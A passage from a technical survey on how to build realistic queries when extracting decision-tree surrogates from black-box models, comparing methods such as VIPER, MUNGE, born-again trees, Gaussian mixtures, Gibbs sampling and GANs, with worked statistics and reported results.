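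*ALIME* (Shankaranarayana and Runje, 2019) both discards and weights queries. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs records, and measures distances between the compressed versions. It drops queries far from the case being explained and gives nearer ones more weight. On three medical data sets, its surrogates fitted better than LIME's and varied less between runs. However, the weights measure closeness to one case, and an impossible query can be close to a real case, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to how realistic the queries are.

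In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) give images a graded score instead of applying a cutoff, because a cutoff treats every image above it alike and is hard for users to set. Their score runs from 0 for a completely grey image to 1 for the original, and they multiply the black box's predicted probability by it. Unlike weighting by p/q, this lowers a suspicious query's predicted probability but keeps its full influence on LIME's surrogate, so the surrogate may partly learn what makes an image look realistic.

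The results were mixed. Qiu and colleagues adapted RISE, which hides random parts of an image, and tested how quickly the black box's confidence fell as they removed the pixels the explanation ranked highest. For one network, the score, where lower is better, improved slightly on the ImageNet photographs, from 0.116 to 0.113, but worsened on a smaller collection, from 0.187 to 0.212. The adapted method did better on both collections when they also multiplied the test's probabilities by their realism score, but that version of the test favours a method built on the same score.

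In a study with 39 participants, people preferred the adjusted explanations for all three methods that Qiu and colleagues modified. The effects were large for RISE and modest for LIME (0.45 to 0.67 standard deviations). The study used only images on which the original and adjusted explanations visibly differed, and participants judged which explanation seemed better without knowing how the black box had reached its answer.

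## Building queries from real records

Analysts can avoid much of the work of weighting and filtering bad queries by starting from real records, in which the features already depend on each other in the right way. The safest queries are unmodified real records. When those run out, several methods make new queries by changing real records slightly, and each has a setting that controls how far a query may depart from its source.

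### Real cases without labels

In model extraction, the black box supplies the labels, so a real case is useful even if its true outcome is unknown. A hospital can query its model on patients who don't yet have a confirmed diagnosis, and a lender can use applicants it refused, who never had a chance to repay.

Fresh records make better queries than the black box's own training records. In *Teacher-Student Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018) used image classifiers that labelled all their training images correctly, but one of them labelled only 78.1% of new images correctly. A surrogate fitted to the training records therefore learns from answers that may be unusually accurate or confident. In *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation*, Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2020) add that reusing the records introduces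 the same sampling error twice, once when training the black box and again when fitting the surrogate.

Few analysts have enough fresh records to supply every node of a tree. At Craven's minimum of 10,000 cases per node, a tree with 32 equally full leaves would need 320,000 records. The records must also come from the population that the black box will serve, which may be a problem if last year's applicants differ from this year's.

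### Simulators and VIPER

A simulator can generate as many realistic cases as the analyst wants. In an early example, Craven worked with a neural network for controlling lifts, and its developers shared their simulator with him.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, present a method called VIPER for black boxes that control something. Such a black box is a policy, which chooses an action in every state of its environment. In the video game Pong, the state includes the position and velocity of the ball and the paddle. Drawing these numbers independently could produce states that no game ever reaches, so VIPER collects its queries by playing:

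1. Play several complete games. The black box chooses the actions in the first round, and the latest extracted tree chooses them in every later round.
2. Run the black box on every state visited, record the action it chooses, and add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
3. Resample the examples, favouring states in which a bad action would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the resampled examples with CART.
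5. After the last round, keep the tree that does best in validation.

The tree has to play because its mistakes can lead to states that the black box would have avoided. Let V(s) be the future reward if the black box plays on from state s, and Q(s, a) the future reward if someone takes action a in s and the black box then takes over. The paper proves that

reward lost by using the tree = the sum of V(s) − Q(s, tree's action), averaged over games the tree plays.

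A tree trained only on the black box's own games could be accurate in all of them and still be unable to recover from its first error.

Step 3 resamples the states, weighting each by V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a), which is the reward lost by taking the worst possible action there. The paper shows why this helps with an artificial example, in which a policy that matches the black box everywhere except the single turn that matters gets no reward, while one that differs at almost every step gets nearly the full reward.

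On Pong, VIPER used 80 rounds of 10 games to produce a 769-node tree that scored a perfect 21, the same as the neural network. DAGGER, an earlier method that also collects states by running the tree but counts all errors equally, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459.

A tree with 769 nodes is too large for anyone to understand as a whole. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person can look up the rules behind any single VIPER action, but nobody can work through a deep tree unaided. VIPER's trees were meant for computer programs to verify, and their size varies with the task. A three-node tree was enough to balance a pole on a cart, while controlling a simulated running robot took 9,757 nodes.

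The reported scores also measure reward rather than fidelity to the original network. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in testing. A verification program then found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. The original network did not have this fault, so the tree described the network poorly in those cases.

An analyst who wants to explain a policy rather than replace it should therefore take states mainly from the black box's own games. Those states follow the data distribution p, whereas VIPER's later rounds and resampling move away from it. Every state VIPER collects is at least possible, because the simulator applies the rules of the game.

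### Born-again trees

Analysts rarely have a simulator for loan applicants or patients, so they usually have to make queries from the records they have. Leo Breiman and Nong Shang's born-again trees method, from 1996, replaces some of a record's values with values from the same columns of other records. Replacing every value this way would amount to sampling each column independently.

Suppose we replace each value independently with probability a, taking every new value from a different random record. Two features keep their original pairing only if neither value changes, which has probability (1 − a)². Otherwise the two values come from different people and are unrelated. A correlation of r therefore falls to

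r(1 − a)².

At a = 0.25, 56% of the queries contain a real pair of values for any two given features and 44% contain an independent draw, so a correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.51. In the example of the 100 workers, the share of queries that describe someone under 30 with at least 15 years' experience falls from 15% to 6.6%.

This is enough to correct the tree for the loan form, where applicants answer the same question three times. With a = 0.25, each answer has a one-in-eight chance of flipping, since half of the replacements match the old value. The three answers then disagree in 33% of the queries, compared with 75% under independent sampling. Splitting on one of the answers gives a gain of 0.23, and splitting on the irrelevant application number gives 0.05, so the tree learner chooses correctly. It would do so for any a below about 0.42.

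*A Comparison of Single Tree Models* (Jiang, 2022) describes a milder version of the procedure, which copies a random record and, half the time, replaces one randomly chosen value. With 13 features, it changes a value in any given pair of features in only one query in 13, so a correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.83. But half of the queries are exact copies of training records, so they give the tree learner no new information about the black box.

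Jiang used this version to extract trees from BART, an ensemble that adds up the predictions of many small trees. The six data sets had between 167 and 1,030 records, and Jiang generated ten queries for each record. The extracted trees predicted significantly better than CART trees trained directly on the data, on all six data sets with a depth limit of three and on five with a limit of four or five, but they were still much less accurate than BART. Since Jiang measured accuracy and tried only one way of generating queries, the improvement could come largely from learning from BART's predictions instead of the noisy outcomes.

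### MUNGE

A random replacement can give a 24-year-old someone else's 30-year career. MUNGE, an algorithm from *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006), greatly reduces this risk by exchanging values only between similar records. The paper's aim was to replace large ensembles with smaller, faster models. *Model Compression and MUNGE*, a blog post that implements the algorithm for continuous features, gives these steps:

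1. Scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, so that income in dollars does not swamp age in years when measuring distances.
2. Take a record and find its nearest neighbour.
3. For each feature, decide at random whether to exchange the two records' values. The chance of an exchange is the swap probability, w.
4. If a feature is to be exchanged, draw the first record's new value from a normal distribution centred on the neighbour's value, and the neighbour's new value from one centred on the first record's old value. The standard deviation of both is the gap between the two old values divided by s, the local variance parameter.
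5. Do this for every record to get one altered copy of the data set, and start again from the original for each further copy.

A 24-year-old with 2 years' experience might have a nearest neighbour who is 26 and has 5 years' experience. If MUNGE exchanges only experience and s is 3, the 24-year-old's new experience is about 5 years, give or take one, and the 26-year-old's is about 2. Both workers are still plausible. A larger s keeps the new values closer to the ones exchanged. For categories, the two records can simply swap values.

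Exchanging values between neighbouring records preserves most of the dependence between features because neighbours are close in every feature. For example, among 1,000 records of two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, a record near the centre is typically about 0.03 standard deviations from its nearest neighbour, while the records have a standard deviation of 0.32 in the direction where they vary least. An exchange therefore hardly moves a record towards the edge of the data. A value from a random record, by contrast, typically differs from the old one by more than a standard deviation.

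MUNGE also preserves some of the correlation between features when the neighbours are poor. All the exchanged values come from the same neighbour, so two features that are both exchanged still come from one record. They are separated only when one is exchanged without the other, which happens with probability 2w(1 − w). Even if the "neighbour" were a random record, a correlation of r would fall only to r(1 − 2w(1 − w)), apart from the effect of the added noise. At w = 0.25, a correlation of 0.9 would fall to 0.56, compared with 0.51 for independent replacement at the same rate.

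On the loan form, MUNGE would produce neither impossible applicants nor new ones. The lender's records contain only four combinations of answers, so nearly every applicant has an identical neighbour, and exchanging values between them changes nothing. The tree learner would split on one of the three answers, as it should, but would learn no more than it could from the original records.

*Model Compression and MUNGE* warns that the synthetic data are very sensitive to both w and s. An analyst can choose their values by extracting a tree with each candidate pair and comparing the trees' fidelity on held-out real records.

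### What the 2006 comparison means for trees

Buciluǎ and colleagues compared MUNGE with other ways of making queries, including naive Bayes density estimation. A naive Bayes model divides the cases into groups and treats the features as independent within each group, so it captures dependence only through differences between the groups. It needs many small groups to describe a narrow diagonal cloud. According to *Distilling Model Knowledge* (Papamakarios, 2015), naive Bayes underperformed in the comparison.

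The experiments differ from model extraction in scope and purpose. Fakoor and colleagues note that they tested only binary classification, with a neural network as the small model. Their goal was to predict well with little compute, and nobody had to read the resulting model.

The advantage of realistic queries should carry over from networks to trees, because it comes from the queries rather than the model fitted to them. It may even be larger for trees, since a small tree has less capacity to spare for unrealistic queries than a network with many weights. Drawing more and more queries probably helps trees less, since a small tree soon reaches the limit of the detail it can represent.

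Liu and colleagues had a single decision tree imitate a random forest and found that MUNGE did about as well as a generative neural network. They again measured the tree's accuracy, so it remains unclear how much MUNGE improves fidelity.

### Adding noise to whole records

Kernel-smoothed resampling picks a real record at random and adds a little noise to each of its values, without using neighbouring records. Zhou and Hooker (2016) use it in *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation* to generate queries for fitting a tree that approximates a random forest or another black box. One application is shortening medical questionnaires, since a patient only has to answer the questions on one path through the tree.

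TREPAN also smooths its data with small bell curves, but it smooths each feature separately, so a query can combine one patient's age with another's blood pressure. Here, all of a query's values come from the same patient. If the features have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of h, a correlation of r becomes

r / (1 + h²),

because the noise increases each feature's variance without changing how the features vary together.

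For two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, we can compare this method with random replacement by how many queries fall outside the ellipses that hold 95% and 99.99% of real cases:

| Queries | Correlation | Outside the 95% ellipse | Outside the 99.99% ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records, unchanged | 0.90 | 5% | 0.01% |
| Noise, h = 0.2 | 0.87 | 8% | 0.06% |
| Noise, h = 0.5 | 0.72 | 26% | 3% |
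| Replacement, a = 0.1 | 0.73 | 13% | 3% |
| Replacement, a = 0.25 | 0.51 | 23% | 8% |
| Independent sampling | 0 | 46% | 18% |

Correlation alone is a poor guide to query quality. Noise with h = 0.5 and replacement with a = 0.1 leave almost the same correlation, but noise puts twice as many queries outside the 95% ellipse. Most of these fall just outside it, because noise moves every record a short distance, while replacement leaves most records intact and moves a few a long way. Queries just outside the ellipse probably do less harm, since a black box is more likely to treat them like the real cases nearby.

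*Approximation Trees* (2018), a later paper on the single-tree method, examines how many queries each node needs. At each node, the algorithm tests whether the best split is significantly better than its rivals. If it is not, the algorithm can draw more queries, up to a cap. The paper extracted several five-layer trees from the same random forest with caps of 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million queries per node. The trees resembled each other more as the cap rose, but this stability is not evidence that the queries were realistic.

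### Redrawing values from their conditional distributions

Fakoor and colleagues also start from a real record and replace its values, but each new value has to fit the rest of the record. Their method, FAST-DAD, trains a neural network to estimate the distribution of each feature given all the others. It then uses Gibbs sampling, redrawing the record's features one at a time, in random order, from these estimated distributions.

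If the conditional distributions are exact, the queries follow the data distribution however long the process runs. With two normal features correlated at 0.9, one round leaves the correlation between them at 0.9. Each new value has a correlation of 0.81 with the value it replaced, so the query still resembles its starting record. After ten rounds, each value's correlation with its starting value is about 0.12, and the query is nearly independent of the original record.

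Estimated conditionals are never exact, and every further round brings the queries closer to what the network has learned and further from the real data. To show what is at stake, Fakoor and colleagues prove a bound on how much a surrogate can disagree with the black box. If each disagreement counts as at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average disagreement on real cases ≤ average disagreement on m queries + √((V + ln(1/δ)) / m) + 2 × TV(p, q),

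where V reflects how varied the permitted surrogates are and TV is the total variation distance. More queries shrink the middle term but do nothing to the last one. Under independent sampling at a correlation of 0.9, the last term alone is 1.02, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The number of rounds therefore involves a trade-off, and a related one applies to a, w, s and h. At one extreme, the queries are copies of the real records, which are perfectly realistic, but the black box's answers to them are already known. At the other, the queries are new but may be unrealistic. Fakoor and colleagues recommend only a few rounds, often one, when the conditional distributions are poorly estimated.

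On 30 data sets, models trained with these extra queries predicted significantly better than models of the same type trained on the original data alone. The models included random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, which are all hard to interpret, so these results too are only indirect evidence about extracted trees.

### Many features, deep nodes and exact formulas

Neighbours become less similar as the number of features grows. The diabetes data described earlier have 384 features and 404 patients. If the features were independent and normally distributed, a patient's nearest neighbour would be only about 11% closer than an average patient, whereas with two features it would be more than 90% closer. Real features depend on each other, which lessens the problem. But the distance counts every feature equally, so two patients who are neighbours overall can still differ widely in the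 two or three features that depend on each other most. When they do, MUNGE behaves more like random exchange.

Adding noise runs into the same difficulty, because records in many dimensions are so far apart that it takes a lot of noise to fill the gaps between them. For N records of n normal features, a common rule of thumb sets the noise at

h = (4 / ((n + 2)N))^(1/(n + 4)).

With 273 patients, as in Craven's heart data, this gives noise of 0.39 standard deviations for two features and 0.67 for 13. Noise of 0.67 standard deviations reduces a correlation of 0.9 between two features to 0.62. An analyst can use less noise, but the queries then cluster tightly around the 273 patients.

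Building queries is even harder at deep nodes because few real records reach them. After five even splits, each node has about 13 of the 404 diabetes patients, so 1,000 queries built from them would include about 77 variations on each patient. These queries can show in detail what the black box predicts for patients very similar to those 13, but they reveal little about others who would reach the same node. Altering all 404 records and keeping only the queries that pass the node's tests gives more variety, but most of the queries are discarded.

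Small changes can also break exact formulas. Suppose a person is 170 cm tall, weighs 70 kg and has a body mass index of 24.2, and their nearest neighbour is 174 cm tall. If MUNGE exchanges only their heights, the first person's index should be 23.1, but the recorded value is still 24.2. Adding separate noise to the three columns also breaks the formula. These queries are impossible but only slightly wrong, and many black boxes will give them the same label as a consistent record. Errors in yes/no columns are more serious. If two neighbours have different types of employment, stored as one-hot columns, exchanging only one of the two columns that differ leaves one person with two types and the other with none.

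Gibbs sampling has the opposite problem when an exact formula links the features, because it can never change their values. For example, any two of height, weight and body mass index determine the third. Gibbs sampling redraws one value at a time given the others, so if the conditional distributions are correct, each draw returns the value already there.

An analyst who knows the formula can change only the height and weight, then calculate the index from them. The analyst can also treat each one-hot group as a single category. But none of these methods can guarantee that a changed record still obeys formulas and rules that nobody has written down.

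## Modelling the joint distribution

A changed record still resembles the record it came from. An analyst can get entirely new cases by fitting a density, which describes how all the features vary together, and drawing queries from it. A good density could supply any number of realistic cases, even for a deep node that only a dozen real records reach, but the analyst also needs a way to draw cases that satisfy the node's tests.

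### Dependence from independent parts

Bastani and colleagues describe the data with a Gaussian mixture, which treats each case as a member of one of K hidden groups, called components. To generate a case, the program picks component j with probability φⱼ, then draws each feature i separately from a normal distribution with mean μⱼᵢ and standard deviation σⱼᵢ. A standard algorithm, expectation maximisation, fits these parameters by estimating how likely each case in the data is to belong to each component, recalculating the components from those estimates, and repeating both steps.

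The features are independent within a component, so a component's cloud can stretch along an axis but cannot tilt. Features can still be correlated across the whole mixture, because the components have different centres. If mᵢ is the overall mean of feature i, then

covariance of features 1 and 2 = the sum of φⱼ(μⱼ₁ − m₁)(μⱼ₂ − m₂) over all components.

A mixture of two equally likely components can have the same correlation as the earlier example of two normal features. Suppose both features have mean +0.95 in one component and −0.95 in the other. Within each component, the features are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.32. The overall covariance is 0.95² = 0.90 and each feature's overall variance is 0.95² + 0.32² = 1.00, so the correlation is 0.9.

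The mixture still has the wrong shape, with two separate round clouds where the real data form one long diagonal cloud. At the centre, where real cases are most common, the mixture's density is about 1,600 times too low. About 24% of real cases have a first feature within 0.3 of its mean, compared with 2% of the mixture's queries. The tails are also too thin, with the first feature more than two standard deviations from its mean in 4.6% of real cases but 0.05% of queries. Unlike the faults of independent sampling, these errors show up in a histogram of a single feature.

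More components fill the gap. About nine, spaced along the diagonal, would cover most of the real cloud without visible breaks. At a correlation of 0.99, the cloud is narrower, so the components must be smaller and about 28 are needed. The number also multiplies across unrelated groups of features. Five independent pairs that each need nine components would together need 9⁵, or 59,049, to cover every combination. Bastani, Bastani and Kim note in *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, a longer version of the work, that a mixture with enough components can fit well-behaved joint distributions. A few hundred records, however, cannot support thousands of components.

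### Drawing cases that reach a node

Independence within components makes it easy to draw queries for a particular node. Each test on the path compares one feature with a threshold, so the tests together confine each feature i to an interval from sᵢ to tᵢ, either end of which may be infinite. The method then works as follows:

1. For each component, calculate the probability that a case belongs to it and satisfies all the tests. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, this is φⱼ times the product, over all features, of Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ).
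2. Pick a component with probability proportional to the result.
3. Draw each feature from that component's normal distribution, cut off at sᵢ and tᵢ.

Suppose a mixture describes workers using two invented components, and a node receives workers aged 40 or younger with more than 10 years' experience:

| | Younger component | Older component |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers | 40% | 60% |
| Age: mean and standard deviation | 25 and 3 | 45 and 8 |
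| Experience: mean and standard deviation | 4 and 2 | 20 and 8 |
| Probability of age ≤ 40 | almost 100% | 26.6% |
| Probability of experience > 10 | 0.1% | 89.4% |
| Share of all workers who belong to the component and pass both tests | 0.05% | 14.3% |

The program therefore uses the older component for 99.6% of the queries at this node. The last row also sums to the probability that a query reaches the node, about 14.3%, which the algorithm needs to calculate gains.

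The born-again method uses rejection sampling, which discards draws that fail a test. This gives queries with exactly the same distribution as direct sampling, so direct sampling saves time but does not make the queries more realistic. Rejection sampling would keep one draw in seven here. After ten even splits it keeps one in 1,024, so 1,000 queries take about a million draws. Discarded draws need no labels, because the program can check the tests before it runs the black box.

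A node's tests can also concentrate a density's errors. In the example, about 13% of the workers that the mixture generates would have started work before age 15, but at the node about 55% would have. The tests select people who are fairly young but have long careers, and age and career length are independent within the mixture's older component. A density that looks acceptable overall can therefore be poor at the deep nodes, where an analyst most needs it.

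### Fidelity and stability

As noted earlier, Bastani and colleagues' trees agreed with the black box better than CART trees did in every problem, but the size of the advantage varied. Here are the F₁ scores on held-out records for three of the data sets, including two results for wine from the workshop paper by Bastani and colleagues:

| Data set | Samples | Black box | Trees extracted with queries | CART |
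|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 97 | Forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | Neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Wine origin | 178 | Forest | 0.938 | 0.890 |
| Wine origin | 178 | Neural network | 0.913 | 0.905 |
| Dermatology | 366 | Forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | 366 | Neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |

The advantage depended on the black box as well as on the amount of data. On the prostate data it was 0.082 for the forest and 0.022 for the network. In problems with numerical outputs, queries reduced the average squared difference from the black box, for example from 0.64 to 0.40 for a forest predicting student grades and from 1.66 to 0.56 for a program controlling a pendulum. The smallest gaps, such as 0.970 against 0.967, could be due to chance, since the comparison includes no measure of spread.

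Stability also improved. With a sample size of 2,000, pairs of trees extracted from the diabetes forest had the same test at 52% of nodes, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000, the figures were 67% and 25%, as mentioned earlier. Bastani and colleagues' method draws a full sample at every node, so a tree of 31 nodes would use 620,000 labels at the larger sample size. If the born-again method divided a single sample of 20,000 among all its nodes, much of its instability comes from having fewer labels.

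None of these comparisons isolates the value of the density. The born-again trees used the same Gaussian mixture, so that comparison reflects differences in how queries were sampled and how many were used. CART used no artificial queries, so its lower scores indicate that queries help, but not that they must come from a mixture. Isolating the density's value would require growing trees with the same algorithm and number of queries, once with queries from the mixture and once with queries from the marginals. Both 2017 papers call for more expressive input distributions in future work.

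### What the theorem guarantees

Bastani and colleagues compare the extracted tree with T*, the tree their greedy procedure would build if it could calculate every gain exactly under the fitted density q. They prove that, for any positive ε and δ, there is a sample size at which the two trees agree on at least 1 − ε of the inputs drawn from q, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof assumes that q is continuous and bounded, and that it gives zero probability to values beyond some limit. A Gaussian mixture extends to infinity, but cutting off its far tails satisfies this last condition with little effect on the tree. The proof also assumes that no two splits tie for best. Under these assumptions, with enough queries, each threshold in the extracted tree comes close to the corresponding threshold in T*. Because the tree has finitely many thresholds, these small errors together send only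 a few inputs down the wrong branch.

For real cases the guarantee is weaker. If the extracted tree agrees with T* on 1 − ε of the inputs from q, it agrees with T* on at least

1 − ε − TV(p, q)

of real cases, where TV is the total variation distance. More queries can reduce ε but not the distance. The theorem also does not say how closely T* itself matches the black box, which depends on the tree's size and on the greedy choice of splits.

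The loan form illustrates the problem, although its yes/no features do not meet the continuity assumption. An analyst who extracted ten trees from large samples of independent queries would probably find the irrelevant application number at the root of all ten, so the trees would be stable but wrong about real applicants.

### 384 features and 404 patients

Any density would be hard to fit to the diabetes data, which cover only 404 patients. Each component of an axis-aligned mixture has 384 means and 384 standard deviations, and with ten components, each would be fitted to about 40 patients on average. Modelling dependence within components would add 73,536 correlations to each one, far more than the data could determine, so ignoring that dependence is partly a necessity here.

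Many of the features are diagnoses, which a patient either has or does not have, and normal distributions fit these badly. A diagnosis that 2% of patients have, coded as 0 or 1, has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.14. A normal distribution with these values produces numbers such as 0.11 or −0.08. A forest that splits the column halfway, at 0.5, will treat anything above 0.5 as "yes". With a single component, the shares are:

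| Patients with the diagnosis | Queries that the forest treats as having it |
|---|---|
| 30% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 2% | 0.03% |
| 1% | less than 0.0001% |

Common diagnoses keep roughly the right frequency, but rare ones almost vanish. A component made up mostly of patients with a rare diagnosis would restore its frequency, but 2% of 404 patients is only eight people, and expectation maximisation is unlikely to fit a separate component to so few.

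At the main healthcare provider, 30% of patients had a diagnosis of unspecified high cholesterol, 2% had mixed high cholesterol and 1% had impaired fasting glucose, a warning sign for diabetes. Impaired fasting glucose never appeared in trees extracted for that provider, but it did appear for another provider, where 10% of patients had the diagnosis. Bastani and colleagues attribute this to the difference in frequency, which could explain it even if the mixture fit the data well. But a poor fit to rare diagnoses would have had the same effect.

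One of the tree's more surprising branches reflected a pattern in the real records, not an artefact of the queries. The tree classed patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice on lowering their risk. Bastani and colleagues then confirmed that patients in this group who had not previously visited a doctor had a higher risk of diabetes than those who had. An analyst can check other unexpected splits in the same way.

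The paper also includes a less independent check, as part of a user study in which 46 graduate students answered questions about the forest by reading either the extracted tree or a list of rules. For four of the questions, Bastani and colleagues computed the forest's answer by averaging its predictions over draws from the mixture. The tree gave the same answer on all four and the rule list on three. If the mixture contains unrealistic patients, the tree and the averaged predictions can agree about them and both be misleading. The fidelity scores avoid this problem because they come from held-out real patients.

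### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network, which Craven suggested as a better instance model for the telephone data, is a diagram in which arrows run from some features, the parents, to the features that depend on them. The joint distribution is the product of one conditional distribution per feature:

q(x) = q(x₁ given its parents) × … × q(xₙ given its parents).

For the 100 workers, an arrow from age to experience is enough. The program first picks an age group, then draws experience from the distribution for that group. No worker under 30 has 15 years' experience, so the network never generates one. The network can also represent an exact formula, for instance by calculating body mass index from the height and weight it has already drawn.

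A network also needs far fewer probabilities than a complete table does. With 20 yes/no features, a complete table has more than a million entries, while a network in which each feature has at most three parents needs at most 160. The analyst must know which arrows to draw, or learn them from the data.

The difficult step is drawing cases that satisfy a node's tests. Suppose a node receives only workers with less than 15 years' experience. Of the 50 such workers in the table, 30 are under age 30, so 60% of the queries should describe workers under that age. If the program drew ages first in their usual proportions and then restricted experience, only 30% would. A test on experience also changes the distribution of age, even though the arrow runs from age to experience.

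Rejection sampling is one way to get this right. Another is to weight each query by the probability that its age group passes the test. The under-30s all pass, so they have a weight of 1, and the older group has a weight of 20/70. The weighted shares are 30 to 20, or 60% under 30. However, when a path has many tests, a few queries can have most of the total weight. Craven suggested combining TREPAN with an algorithm for inference in Bayesian networks, which would calculate the conditional distributions directly. This works well for simple diagrams, but the computation can grow exponentially when many features have several parents.

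TREPAN's m-of-n tests add to the difficulty. A patient can meet at least four of ten conditions in 848 ways, and the conditions become dependent on each other once a case passes the test. Even with independent features, Craven did not allow the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path, because finding a case that satisfied both could be a hard search problem.

### Generative adversarial networks

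A neural network can also learn to generate records without an explicit formula for their density. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into artificial records, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training improves both, which should make the artificial records more realistic.

Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018), in *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, used these records as queries to a random forest of 500 trees. They trained a single regression tree to reproduce the forest's predicted probabilities, generating nine artificial records for each real one. As alternatives, they used MUNGE or only the training records. The Higgs results in the table are accuracy. The others are AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

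| Data set (training records) | Forest | Tree trained without the forest | Forest's answers on training records | With MUNGE | With GAN queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs (1,000) | 66.4% | 56.2% | 56.5% | 58.3% | 59.0% |
| Higgs (100,000) | 72.6% | 62.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 69.6% |
| Gamma telescope (10,000) | 0.935 | 0.785 | 0.895 | 0.909 | 0.918 |
| Web pages (5,000) | 0.889 | 0.731 | 0.856 | 0.878 | 0.882 |

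GAN queries gave the best tree each time, even though Liu and colleagues reported MUNGE's best result over all the settings they tried. But the advantage over MUNGE was small except on the larger Higgs set, where the paper's text gives 68.5% instead of 69.6%. In the later version of the paper, *Teacher-Student Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, the two methods performed about equally well.

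The experiment also measured the trees' accuracy on the true labels, not their agreement with the forest. Liu and colleagues wanted the trees to be a fast substitute for the forest, not a readable one. They set no limit on depth, so a tree trained on hundreds of thousands of cases could have had far too many leaves for anyone to follow.

Another experiment in the paper comes closer to isolating the value of a good generator. Liu and colleagues had a small neural network learn from a larger photograph classifier, using only GAN images as queries, and varied only how long the GAN had trained. Images from a GAN with little training greatly reduced the small network's accuracy, which rose steadily as the GAN improved, so the quality of the queries mattered, at least for images.

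Combining real and artificial images worked better than using either alone. The small network reached 71.5% accuracy with training images only and 76.7% when 80% of the images came from the GAN. Similar mixtures reduced its accuracy when it learned directly from the images' class labels instead of from the large network. In that case, if the generator produces an image of the wrong class, the image enters the training data with the wrong label. In extraction, the black box provides the labels, so only the inputs can be unrealistic.

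### Newer generators

Recent work offers many more ways to generate tabular data. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from records, then generate new records from pure noise. Tabular foundation models are large networks pretrained on many tables, so they can make predictions about a new table without further training. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025), one such model, TabPFN, can also generate records by approximating the joint distribution of features and outcomes. Generation is slow, so rejection sampling at deep nodes would take a lot of computing time.

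*GEAR* (Qin, Zhu et al., 2026) tested several generators as sources of queries: a copula, a GAN called CTGAN, a diffusion model and TabPFGen, which generates new records from a table without training on it first. The black boxes were tabular foundation models, and the goal was to train smaller, faster models. The small model first learns from the black box's answers on generated records, up to 40 for each real one. It then trains on the real records, using both their true labels and the black box's predictions.

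The first stage carries a theoretical penalty of

B × TV(p, q) + 2C / √M,

where M is the number of queries and B and C are constants. As in Fakoor and colleagues' bound, extra queries shrink only the term that depends on M. This matches the paper's finding that the benefit of extra queries levels off at a point that depends on the generator.

On binary classification tasks, small neural networks trained in both stages had an AUC 1.76 to 2.19 points higher than those trained with the black box's predictions on real records alone. This suggests that generated queries help, but AUC again measured agreement with the true outcomes. The small models were neural networks and ensembles of boosted trees, which people cannot easily read.

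The second stage would also need to change if the goal were an explanation. A foundation model predicts from a table of labelled records, so it could repeat the label of any record already in that table. To prevent this, Qin and colleagues remove a group of records from the table before predicting their labels. Because the table changes with each group, the predictions come from several slightly different black boxes. That is reasonable for training an accurate substitute, but someone who wants to explain one particular black box should query that one.

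*MotherTree* (2026) includes a comparison with a more readable model, a CART tree trained with help from TabPFN. The procedure copies each real record, draws a label for the copy at random according to TabPFN's predicted probabilities, and adds the labelled copy to the original data. It generates no new inputs, so it does not test a density model.

Researchers usually judge generators in other ways. *TabFORGE* (2026), for example, trains models on synthetic data and tests how well they predict real outcomes. A generator can do well on this test by reproducing the main patterns in the data, even if some of its records are impossible. *TabKD* (2026) argues that even realistic records may not cover the black box's decision boundaries, which a surrogate most needs to learn.

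*Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (2026) examines a case that TabPFN handles badly, in which two features both influence a third, as the two switches control the corridor lamp. But in the paper's comparisons on this problem, none of five other generators produced better data than TabPFN, although two of them received the true causal diagram. The comparisons measured data quality, so they do not show which generator would give the most faithful tree.

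### Gaps, rules and rare groups

A smooth density tends to fill in gaps between real cases. Suppose the real data consist of the two round clouds from the first example, and an analyst fits a single normal distribution with the same correlation of 0.9. About 24% of queries drawn from it have a first feature within 0.3 of that feature's mean, compared with 2% of real cases. GANs can have the same problem because a typical generator's output changes continuously with its random input. As the input moves between values that produce two separate clusters, the output must cross the space between them.

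Exact rules are hard to capture with a smooth density. In the mixture of two groups of workers, about 1.3% of the queries have a negative value for experience. A one-hot group of five employment types needs at least five components, one for each type, for independent draws within a component to reliably give exactly one "yes". Three unrelated groups of five would need 125 components. Treating each group as a single categorical variable avoids the one-hot problem.

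A model of the joint distribution can miss rare groups. A group that makes up one patient in 400 has a 36% chance of being absent from 404 records, and a density fitted to those records has no information about it. If one or two such patients are present, a mixture may absorb them into a larger component. A GAN can lose them through mode collapse, in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of case in the data. The surrogate then gets little training on how the black box treats the missing group.

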